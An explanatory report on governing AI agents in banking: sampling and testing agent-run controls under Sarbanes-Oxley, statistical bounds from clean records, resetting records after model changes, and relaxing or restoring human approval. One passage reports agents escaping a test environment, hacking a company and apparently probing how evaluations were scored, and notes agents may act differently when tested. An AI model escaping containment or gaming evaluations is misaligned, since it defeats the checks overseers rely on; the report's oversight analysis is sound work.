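Some payment firms already let software approve routine cases and send people only the exceptions. Maverick Payments, which handles card payments for merchants, uses AI to automatically open accounts for low-risk merchants with predictable profiles, according to PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*. Applications with conflicting information or unfamiliar business practices need further review. The consultancy EY recommends that banks take a similar approach, which it calls "human-by-exception", because staff cannot approve every small decision at machine speed.

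Tim Joslyn, chief technology officer of the payments company Paymentology, told PYMNTS that agents should earn autonomy "with evidence". He suggests running an agent in shadow mode, in which it receives the same information as an employee and records what it would do but takes no action. The company using the agent then compares its proposals with the employee's decisions and the outcomes. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but describing it does not show that it works. Paymentology collaborated with PYMNTS on its report, so Joslyn is not a neutral observer.

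Exception review depends on the software recognizing the exceptions. PYMNTS's *Better Technology Alone Won’t Give Software the Final Say* (2026), based on an interview with a Maverick executive, notes that similar merchant data can hide different payment risks. If two merchants look alike to the software, it will approve both, and a person will see the riskier one only if it turns up in a random sample of approved accounts.

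*98% to 1%*, from the vendor causaLens, describes a financial firm with about 105,000 money laundering alerts a month, of which 95 to 98 percent were false. More than 50 full-time staff had been reviewing them. In the first phase, causaLens reports, its agents investigated the alerts and cleared false ones by themselves, without missing any genuine matches.

That zero is more reassuring the more genuine matches the test included. If there were 100, the true miss rate could still be about 3 percent, or roughly 60 to 155 missed matches a month at this firm. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the agents would have to classify 299 genuine matches without missing any. Since only 2 to 5 percent of alerts are genuine, people would have to check a random sample of about 6,000 to 15,000 alerts to find that many. That is at most about a seventh of the alerts the firm's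 staff used to review every month.

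## Testing agent-run controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A bank samples its agent's work to learn how often the agent is wrong. The bank's auditor may also have to test the agent, because the bank tells investors each year whether its controls work.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a US public company's management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, the process that gives reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. The process includes controls against unauthorized payments large enough to affect those statements, so maker-checker can be part of it. A key control is one the company relies on to prevent or detect a material error.

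At larger companies, an outside auditor must test these controls too. In May, the SEC proposed limiting this requirement to companies whose publicly held shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). Every public company would still have to assess its own controls (Weaver, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*). The SEC had not approved the plan by September 21, when Umesh's *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026) reported on accounting firms' efforts to protect their fees. An advisory council to the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, considers the $2 billion threshold too broad (CAQ, *Audit Committee Insights*, 2026).

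US banks face a parallel rule, 12 CFR Part 363, based on assets instead of share value. On January 1, 2026, the threshold for its internal-control assessment and auditor's report rose from $1 billion to $5 billion, according to the National Law Review. The FDIC's final rule, *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, also ties most of the thresholds it covers to future inflation. If the SEC adopted its proposal, a bank with $12 billion in assets and $1.5 billion in publicly held shares would still need an auditor's report under Part 363.

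### How auditors test controls today

Auditors of public companies follow *AS 2201*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). *AS 2201* requires auditors to test both a control's design and its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect material errors when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. The operation is effective if such people actually operate it that way. For example, suppose an accountant must compare the ledger with the bank statement every day. The design is deficient if the procedure leaves out foreign currency accounts, and the operation is deficient if the accountant skips Fridays.

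A material weakness is a deficiency in internal control, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time, even if no misstatement has occurred. A company with even one material weakness can't call its internal control effective.

For a control that a person operates, auditors usually choose a sample size based on how often the control runs. AS 2201 sets no numbers, but these ranges are common in practice:

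| How often the control runs | Typical sample for a year |
|---|---|
| Annually | 1 |
| Quarterly | 2 |
| Monthly | 2 to 5 |
| Weekly | 5 to 15 |
| Daily | 20 to 40 |
| Many times a day | 25 to 60 |

These samples are small. An auditor who tests a control on 25 of 250 days and finds no failures can be 95 percent confident only that it failed on no more than about one day in ten. Auditors can accept this because they give an opinion on the company's controls as a whole, not on each one.

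A fixed automated control needs less testing. If a program blocks any payment above $10,000 that lacks an approval, it will treat the next such payment the same way, so an auditor may test it with one payment of each type. In later years, AS 2201 lets the auditor skip even that test if the controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work and the auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed.

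### Why an agent fits neither method

The test of one relies on the same input always producing the same output. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and the bank may not be able to prevent this by changing the model's settings. An agent that matches a difficult entry correctly nine times out of ten would probably pass a single test.

The agent may also change during the year. Under AS 2201, purchased software is a good candidate for reduced testing when changes are unlikely, for instance because the vendor does not let customers modify the code. But if a model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can still modify the code even though the bank can't. The bank's staff can also change the agent's behavior without changing the program, by editing its prompt, its tools or the documents it consults.

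Sampling by frequency handles varied outputs better, but it assumes that the control in March is roughly the same as the control in November. If the model changed in July, a March sample is weak evidence about how the control worked afterward. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the consultancy Uniqus, lists four assumptions behind existing controls, including that systems behave deterministically and that changes arrive through managed releases, but an agent can violate both.

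When a vendor's service is part of the bank's internal control, the auditor needs evidence that the relevant controls at the vendor work. Under AS 2201, a report that describes those controls without testing them is not evidence that they operate effectively. A bank that can't get a suitable report can instead redo a selection of the agent's work itself. Management stays responsible for the financial statements and for internal control, and cannot shift that responsibility to a technology supplier. This is the main point of a December 3 statement by the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, as summarized in a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). The statement's title ends "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

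### When the agent performs the reconciliation

Suppose an agent compares the bank's ledger each day with the bank's account at another bank. Fixed rules match 360 of the roughly 400 entries, and the agent judges the other 40, such as three ledger entries that may add up to one transfer. It refers anything it can't match to an accountant.

The most detailed guidance on the records to keep is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). COSO, a private body that five accounting and finance associations sponsor, wrote the framework US companies commonly use to assess their controls. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* says the new guidance does not update that framework or set required controls. For a control that relies on AI output, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, and show how it resolved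 exceptions.

The auditor also needs to know that the agent worked from the right statement. Amendments to the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, apply in full to audits of calendar year 2026, according to CalCPA, a California accountants' association. When a company gives its auditor electronic information from an outside source, such as a bank statement, the auditor must find out how the company received and processed it, and then either check whether anyone altered it or test the controls that would prevent this. If the agent extracts figures from a PDF, that is part of the processing. Getting the statement directly from the other bank is simpler for the tester.

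The likely weakness is a wrong match, because it removes a difference from the list that people investigate. Testers can't find wrong matches by sampling only the items that the agent referred to an accountant, so they must also sample the matches. Omissions are even harder to find. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system stopped recording a monthly expense after the supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills. There was no wrong entry to sample, and the team found the error only when it compared the month's totals with what it expected.

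### When the agent reviews a person's work

An agent could instead review the journal entries that accountants prepare. The auditor then needs a record of each entry and document the agent received, what it concluded, and how staff resolved its objections. The auditor also must know who can edit the agent's instructions. COSO recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its outputs.

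If the agent reviews 300 entries in a month and objects to none, the log looks the same whether every entry was right or the agent had stopped working. AS 2201 does not let an auditor infer that a control works because the rest of the audit found no errors. The best evidence is therefore the share of entries with known errors that the agent catches. Its written explanations are much weaker evidence. The agent may catch fewer errors if the accountant used a similar model.

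### When a person reviews the agent's work

A manager's approval does not by itself remove the bank's need to test the agent. According to COSO, a company is relying on the agent if the manager approves its matches using only the agent's output. If the manager redoes all or some of the matches and documents the result, the company is not relying on the agent and may need less evidence about it.

The auditor has to establish that the reviewer actually checked something. AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and redoing the control. Asking is never enough by itself. The records of a review also differ in strength:

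| Record | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Name and time of approval | Someone with that login approved |
| Documents opened and time on screen | The reviewer could have read the evidence |
| A question to the agent's owner, and the correction that followed | The reviewer noticed at least one problem |
| The reviewer's own matches, saved before the agent's appeared | The reviewer reached a separate conclusion |
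| Results on planted errors | How often the reviewer catches errors of that kind |

The fourth record is probably the best for daily use, because the reviewer produces it by doing the work. If software picks ten of the 40 judged matches at random and the reviewer spends three minutes on each, the review takes half an hour a day and costs about $10,000 a year at $80 an hour. The auditor can redo some of the same matches and compare the answers. The reviewer should also write down in advance what size of difference requires investigation. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether an unexplained $5,000 difference was acceptable or overlooked.

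### Whether an agent can perform a key control

AS 2201 neither permits nor forbids AI agents performing controls. Under the standard, an effective control may sometimes fail, which helps the case for agents. But auditors must also test whether "the person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence, and it is unclear how to apply this to software that makes judgments.

Finance chiefs at large companies are fairly open to relying less on human review. *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* describes a framework from Financial Executives International, whose committee of controllers and chief accounting officers recommends testing an AI system's outcomes instead of its inner workings. A company can use four approaches, alone or in combination: human review, performance tests, comparison with other models, and monitoring the outputs for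 anomalies. In *AI's transformative role in financial reporting*, KPMG expects a gradual shift from human review toward "more automated and AI-centric controls" as confidence grows. Both groups have an interest in this shift, since the companies would save labor and KPMG advises on AI.

COSO includes similar methods but is more cautious. It tells companies to treat AI outputs as assertions that need evidence, and to have people corroborate them in proportion to the risk. Where the effects are significant, it suggests keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision. Under that advice, an agent could propose a large loan-loss estimate but should not be the control over it.

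Regulators have left the question open. In June, Michal Dusza, an SEC deputy chief accountant, said the field was changing too fast for prescriptive rules, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the PCAOB created a process that month for audit firms to consult its staff about applying its standards.

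The argument for testing outcomes is convincing for a reconciliation, because a tester can check whether two entries match. It is much weaker for an estimate whose accuracy nobody will know for years. A bank that wants an agent to perform a key control should start with controls like reconciliations and agree on the tests with its auditor before the year begins.

### A test plan for the daily reconciliation

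Suppose the agent reconciles the account on 250 days in the year. The vendor replaces the model on July 1, and the bank rewrites the prompt in early October. The agent therefore has three versions that year, with A running for 125 days, B for 65 and C for 60. The tester, who does not work for the team that runs the agent, treats each version as a separate control.

| Test | What the tester does | Size |
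|---|---|---|
| Change log | Compares the model, prompt and tools in each day's log with the approved changes | All 250 days |
| Completeness | Compares the entries the agent received with the ledger and the other bank's statement | 25 days per version |
| Repeat the work | Redoes the 40 judged matches without seeing the agent's answers | The same 25 days |
| Planted differences | Adds known errors to a copy of the accounts | 59 per version |
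| Rerun | Gives the agent the same difficult entries again | 20 entries per version, 30 times each |
| Referred items | Follows items from the agent to the accountant's resolution | 25 per version |

The tester checks the change log first because the other samples depend on it. If the daily logs contain a fourth version that nobody approved, the change controls have failed, and the tester needs another sample. The list of approved changes should come from the system that installs them and from the vendor's notices, not from a spreadsheet that the agent's team maintains.

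A single sample of 25 days spread evenly over the year would include only six from version C. If C had failed on six of its 60 days, the sample would have about a 48 percent chance of including at least one of those failures, compared with about 97 percent if it included 25 days from C. Redoing 40 matches for each sampled day, at three minutes per match, takes two hours, so testing 75 days would take 150 hours and cost $12,000, compared with $4,000 for 25 days.

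The bank may not need all 75. The auditor's opinion on internal control applies to the end of the year, so version C matters most. The auditor has to test A and B only if the audit of the financial statements relies on them. If the bank rewrote the prompt on December 20, only a few days would remain to test, so the bank should avoid changes in the last two months unless it has to fix a fault.

The tester needs planted differences because real ones may be rare, and if so, 25 clean days would be little evidence that the agent can find them. If the agent finds all 59 planted differences, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of similar differences.

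The rerun measures consistency. If the agent gets an entry right 90 percent of the time, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of exposing at least one error, and 30 attempts have a 96 percent chance. The tester should compare the matches, not the wording of the explanations, and should test each version while it is still running because the vendor may withdraw an old model. Thirty identical answers can all be wrong, so the rerun can't replace redoing the work.

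Suppose the tester finds one wrong match, for $60,000, in the 25 days from version C. The tester can then be 95 percent confident that C failed on no more than eight of its 60 days, compared with five if the test had found no failures. The control may still be effective, but the bank should have set its tolerance before the test, or it will be tempted to choose one that the result satisfies. COSO suggests setting tolerances for several measures instead of using a single pass or fail.

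The tester then works out how serious the failure could be. If the 40 judged entries total $500,000 a day and nobody else checks them until the end of a 21-day month, up to $10.5 million is exposed. Suppose a $3 million error would be material to this bank. If an accountant compares the two balances each month and investigates any unexplained difference above $1 million, that review could keep the deficiency from being a material weakness, provided the auditor tests the review and finds it effective. With a threshold of $5 million, the review could not do this, because a material error could pass both controls.

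## Relaxing approval as an agent's record grows

If an agent keeps passing its tests, the bank will want to require approval for fewer of its actions, because reviewing 100 wires a day at $4 each costs about $100,000 a year. The bank can relax approval in four stages. The figures below are illustrative and assume an agent that prepares 100 wires a day to suppliers the bank already pays.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving up |
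|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent records what it would pay, and a clerk prepares the real wire | 500 wires with every disagreement explained and no serious error by the agent |
| Approval of every action | The agent prepares each wire and a person approves it | 3,000 wires, including a quarter-end, with no errors found, and checkers who catch at least 70 percent of planted errors |
| Approval above a limit | The agent releases small wires alone, and a person approves the rest | A year of samples within the error limit, and possible losses that the bank can absorb |
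| Sampling afterwards | The agent releases every action of this type, and people review a sample | None |

An agent that refunds fees could reach the last stage. For wires, the third stage is probably as far as it should go.

In shadow running, the clerk's decision is a useful comparison, but it can be wrong. A clerk who gets one payment in 200 wrong will make two or three mistakes in 500 wires, so someone has to investigate each disagreement before counting it as the agent's error. The FSB's June draft describes a large bank that compared a new machine-learning model for its trading business with the older method. The new model did not consistently do better, and its training data did not represent the data it would work with. The bank postponed the model and kept the old method.

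The draft also notes that firms often first use AI in non-critical work and extend it to critical operations as they "gain comfort with use". Comfort alone is a poor test, because staff can grow comfortable with an agent whose mistakes they miss. The draft's advice to set performance thresholds before seeing the results, where possible, is a better basis for deciding when to extend an agent's use.

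### What a clean record supports

If checkers catch every error, the chance of finding none in n actions is (1 − p)^n, as with sampling. The bank can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any error rate that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A record of 3,000 clean actions therefore supports an error rate below 0.1 percent.

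Real checkers miss some errors. If they catch a share d of all errors, they find errors at a rate of p × d, and the bound becomes 3 / (n × d).

| Share of errors that checkers catch | Upper bound after 3,000 actions with no errors found | Actions needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | 4,300 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 13.6% | 0.74% | 22,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 60,000 |

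The last two catch rates, the overall rate and the rate after 50 or more prompts, come from Anthropic's test of people who reviewed a coding agent's commands. A bank's checkers may catch a much larger share of errors. But if they caught only 5 percent, an agent that got nearly one wire in 50 wrong could still have no errors on its record.

The catch rate does not affect how far the bank can raise its review limit, because reviews prevent losses only from the errors that checkers catch, and the record counts those same errors. If each review costs $4 and the recovery rate is 20 percent, 3,000 wires with no errors found support raising the limit from $1,430 to $5,000. A low catch rate is still a problem, because it means that more wrong wires may have been going out all along.

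Requiring a perfect record will hold back many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the 0.1 percent target, has a 78 percent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 actions. The bank could decide in advance to allow one error, but it would then need about 4,700 actions to support the claim that the agent meets the same target.

The bank shouldn't restart the count after every error and wait for a clean run. An agent with an error rate of 0.2 percent, twice the target, has only a 0.25 percent chance of completing any particular 3,000 actions without an error. But if the bank lets it keep trying, the agent will produce a clean run after about 200,000 actions on average, which takes less than ten weeks at 3,000 actions a day.

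### What the record leaves out

Suppose 2,980 of the 3,000 clean wires were below $5,000 and 20 were above $50,000. The 20 large wires support only the claim that the agent's error rate on large wires is below 14 percent. Pooling them with the small wires would lower that limit a lot, but it assumes that the agent handles both equally well. Large payments are more likely to involve staged contracts, foreign currency or a disputed invoice, and they are more attractive to thieves.

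Rare, severe losses may not appear in the agent's record. If a fault sends $2 million to the wrong account once in every 100,000 wires, there is a 97 percent chance that it will not occur in 3,000 wires. Yet the fault costs an average of $20 a wire before any recovery, five times the cost of a review. The bank would need 300,000 clean wires, or about 12 years at 100 a day, to rule out an error rate that low. A cap on the amount the agent can release alone prevents the $2 million loss immediately.

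The count is also valid only if errors are independent. An agent that takes 3,000 actions a day could complete its record in one quiet day without encountering a month-end, a new invoice layout or a bank holiday. The bank should therefore require a minimum period and a minimum variety of cases as well as a number of actions.

### Which changes reset the count

A record describes one version of an agent doing one kind of work. These rules are a reasonable starting point:

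| Change | What happens to the count |
|---|---|
| New model version | It returns to zero |
| New prompt or tool | It returns to zero, unless a large replay of past cases gives the same decisions |
| New group of customers or suppliers | It starts at zero for that group only |
| Higher approval limit | It starts at zero for payments between the old limit and the new one |
| New type of fraud | It returns to zero for the payments that the fraud could affect |

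The FSB's draft warns that a version change can make an AI system perform worse, and that small changes to a prompt's wording can significantly change a language model's output. Because vendors can change a model without adequate notice, some of the banks in the draft's case studies put notification clauses in their contracts and watch vendors' release notes. Unless a bank can find out when the model changes, it can't know which actions to count in the agent's record.

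After a prompt change, the bank can run the new version on stored cases. If it makes the same decisions as the old version on 3,000 past wires, the change probably affects fewer than 0.1 percent of similar wires. Adding this to the old bound of 0.1 percent gives a new bound of roughly 0.2 percent. Replaying only 100 cases would add three percentage points instead, so it would do little to preserve a record this good.

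After a reset, an agent handling 100 wires a day needs six weeks to reach 3,000 wires. If its vendor replaced the model every quarter, the agent would spend almost half its time under full approval. The bank can shorten that time by running the new version in shadow while the old one keeps working, provided the vendor still makes the old one available.

Fraudsters adapt to the approval rule as well as to the agent. The agent's record comes from a period when a person approved every wire, so a thief had to get past both the agent and the checker. Once the agent can release wires of up to $5,000 alone, a forged invoice for $4,900 has to fool only the agent. A sudden rise in invoices just below the limit is a reason to restore approval for them, even if nobody has confirmed fraud.

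An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In July 2026, according to The Express Tribune, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. If an agent can adjust its actions to the scoring, a good score is weaker evidence of what it will do when nobody is scoring it. The incident does not show, however, that a payment agent would behave better in a trial than in live work.

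The bank can reduce this problem by making the trial look like ordinary work, with the same documents, tools and instructions, and by hiding from the agent which stage it is in. The bank should also sample the agent's actions heavily just after each promotion and compare the results with the earlier record. The FSB's draft notes that some of an agent's wrong actions may appear only in a live environment, so shadow results should never count toward the 3,000.

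### Moving an agent back

A bank should tighten approval more quickly than it relaxes it, and software should do the tightening without waiting for a meeting. In the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent, a separate check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. A bank could similarly restore full approval after the gate rejects several of an agent's payments in a row.

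The trigger needs to tolerate some errors that reviewers find in samples. Suppose the bank looks at the latest 1,000 sampled actions and reviewers recognize every error.

| Trigger | Chance of moving back a good agent (0.02% wrong) | Chance of moving back a bad agent (0.5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 18% | 99% |
| Two errors | 2% | 96% |

Waiting for a second error before returning an agent to stricter approval makes sense for small, recoverable mistakes, because it avoids most false alarms and misses few bad agents. A single payment to a thief, an attempt to use a forbidden tool, or an unapproved version in the log should return the agent to stricter approval at once.

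The FSB's draft suggests further testing and closer monitoring when results cause mild concern, and allows firms to restrict a system to lower-risk work until the concern passes. For example, a bank might lower the agent's limit from $5,000 to $1,000, or require approval again for only one supplier's invoices.

A bank can restore human approval only if it has people available to do it. Checking a hundred wires takes five hours a day, which one person can manage. An agent that prepares 3,000 payments a day would need 25 checkers, and the bank may have moved them to other jobs a year earlier. The bank should decide in advance how far to slow the agent down if it has too few checkers.

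### How banks and users relax approval now

According to the FSB's draft, more mature organizations already use agent "certification", in which they review an agent, approve it for use within defined boundaries, and record its status and permitted scope in an inventory. The recorded scope helps when several departments reuse one agent, because a certificate for summarizing invoices should not let another team use the agent to pay invoices.

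The draft does not name these banks. It also gives no error rate or number of actions that an agent needs for certification, so a bank cannot take a threshold from it. A useful certificate for payments should at least state the agent's version, its payment limit and which changes cancel the certificate.

Payment firms describe the requirement in similarly general terms. PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026), based on an interview with Matt Pearce of the payments company i2c, reports that removing a manual approval takes "confidence that an institution can explain" and a decision it can defend. A record with a known catch rate and a list of resets would help a bank explain and defend its decision. Pearce expects people to keep reviewing high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years.

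The best measurements of how people relax approval come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or someone stops it.)

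Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether the users' trust was justified. The product requires approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect users adjusting the settings to their taste. Users who were unhappy with the agent may also have left before their 750th session.

A bank can rely less than a programmer on interrupting an agent when something goes wrong, because an instant payment is final before anyone can step in, while a bad edit to code can often be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, but almost half of the activity there was software engineering. Most of a payment agent's actions may be irreversible.

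Users also give away more authority than they may realize. Anthropic reported in August that, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A bank could make the same mistake by exempting payments to existing suppliers while the agent can still edit the supplier list. Whoever approves a promotion should therefore review all of the agent's permissions, and checkers should not be able to relax the rules themselves.

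### Earned autonomy and permanent approval

The case for earned autonomy is that human attention is limited and a bank should focus it where errors are likely. Manual approval may not be safer, either. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode. The gap may partly reflect different work, since users chose the mode themselves, or a test that favored the product, since Anthropic sells it.

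*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its growing capability. A bank can therefore require a person to approve some of its agent's actions even if the agent is excellent. The FSB's draft similarly suggests that a board could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Even Anthropic, which made automatic review the default, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

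The case for permanently requiring approval is strongest when actions are rare and mistakes are severe. A bank that sends 20 wires a year above $10 million would need 150 years of wires without an error to support an error rate below 0.1 percent, and no version of the agent will be in use that long. Having two people spend an hour on each wire would cost the bank $3,200 a year, while one mistake could cost it more than $10 million.

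By contrast, earned autonomy suits frequent small actions well, provided the bank keeps its caps and samples. A record builds up quickly, each mistake costs little and the reviews are expensive. A decision to cut a customer off from their money may be just as frequent, but a low error rate does not settle whether a person should make it, because the customer may need someone who can hear an objection and change the decision.
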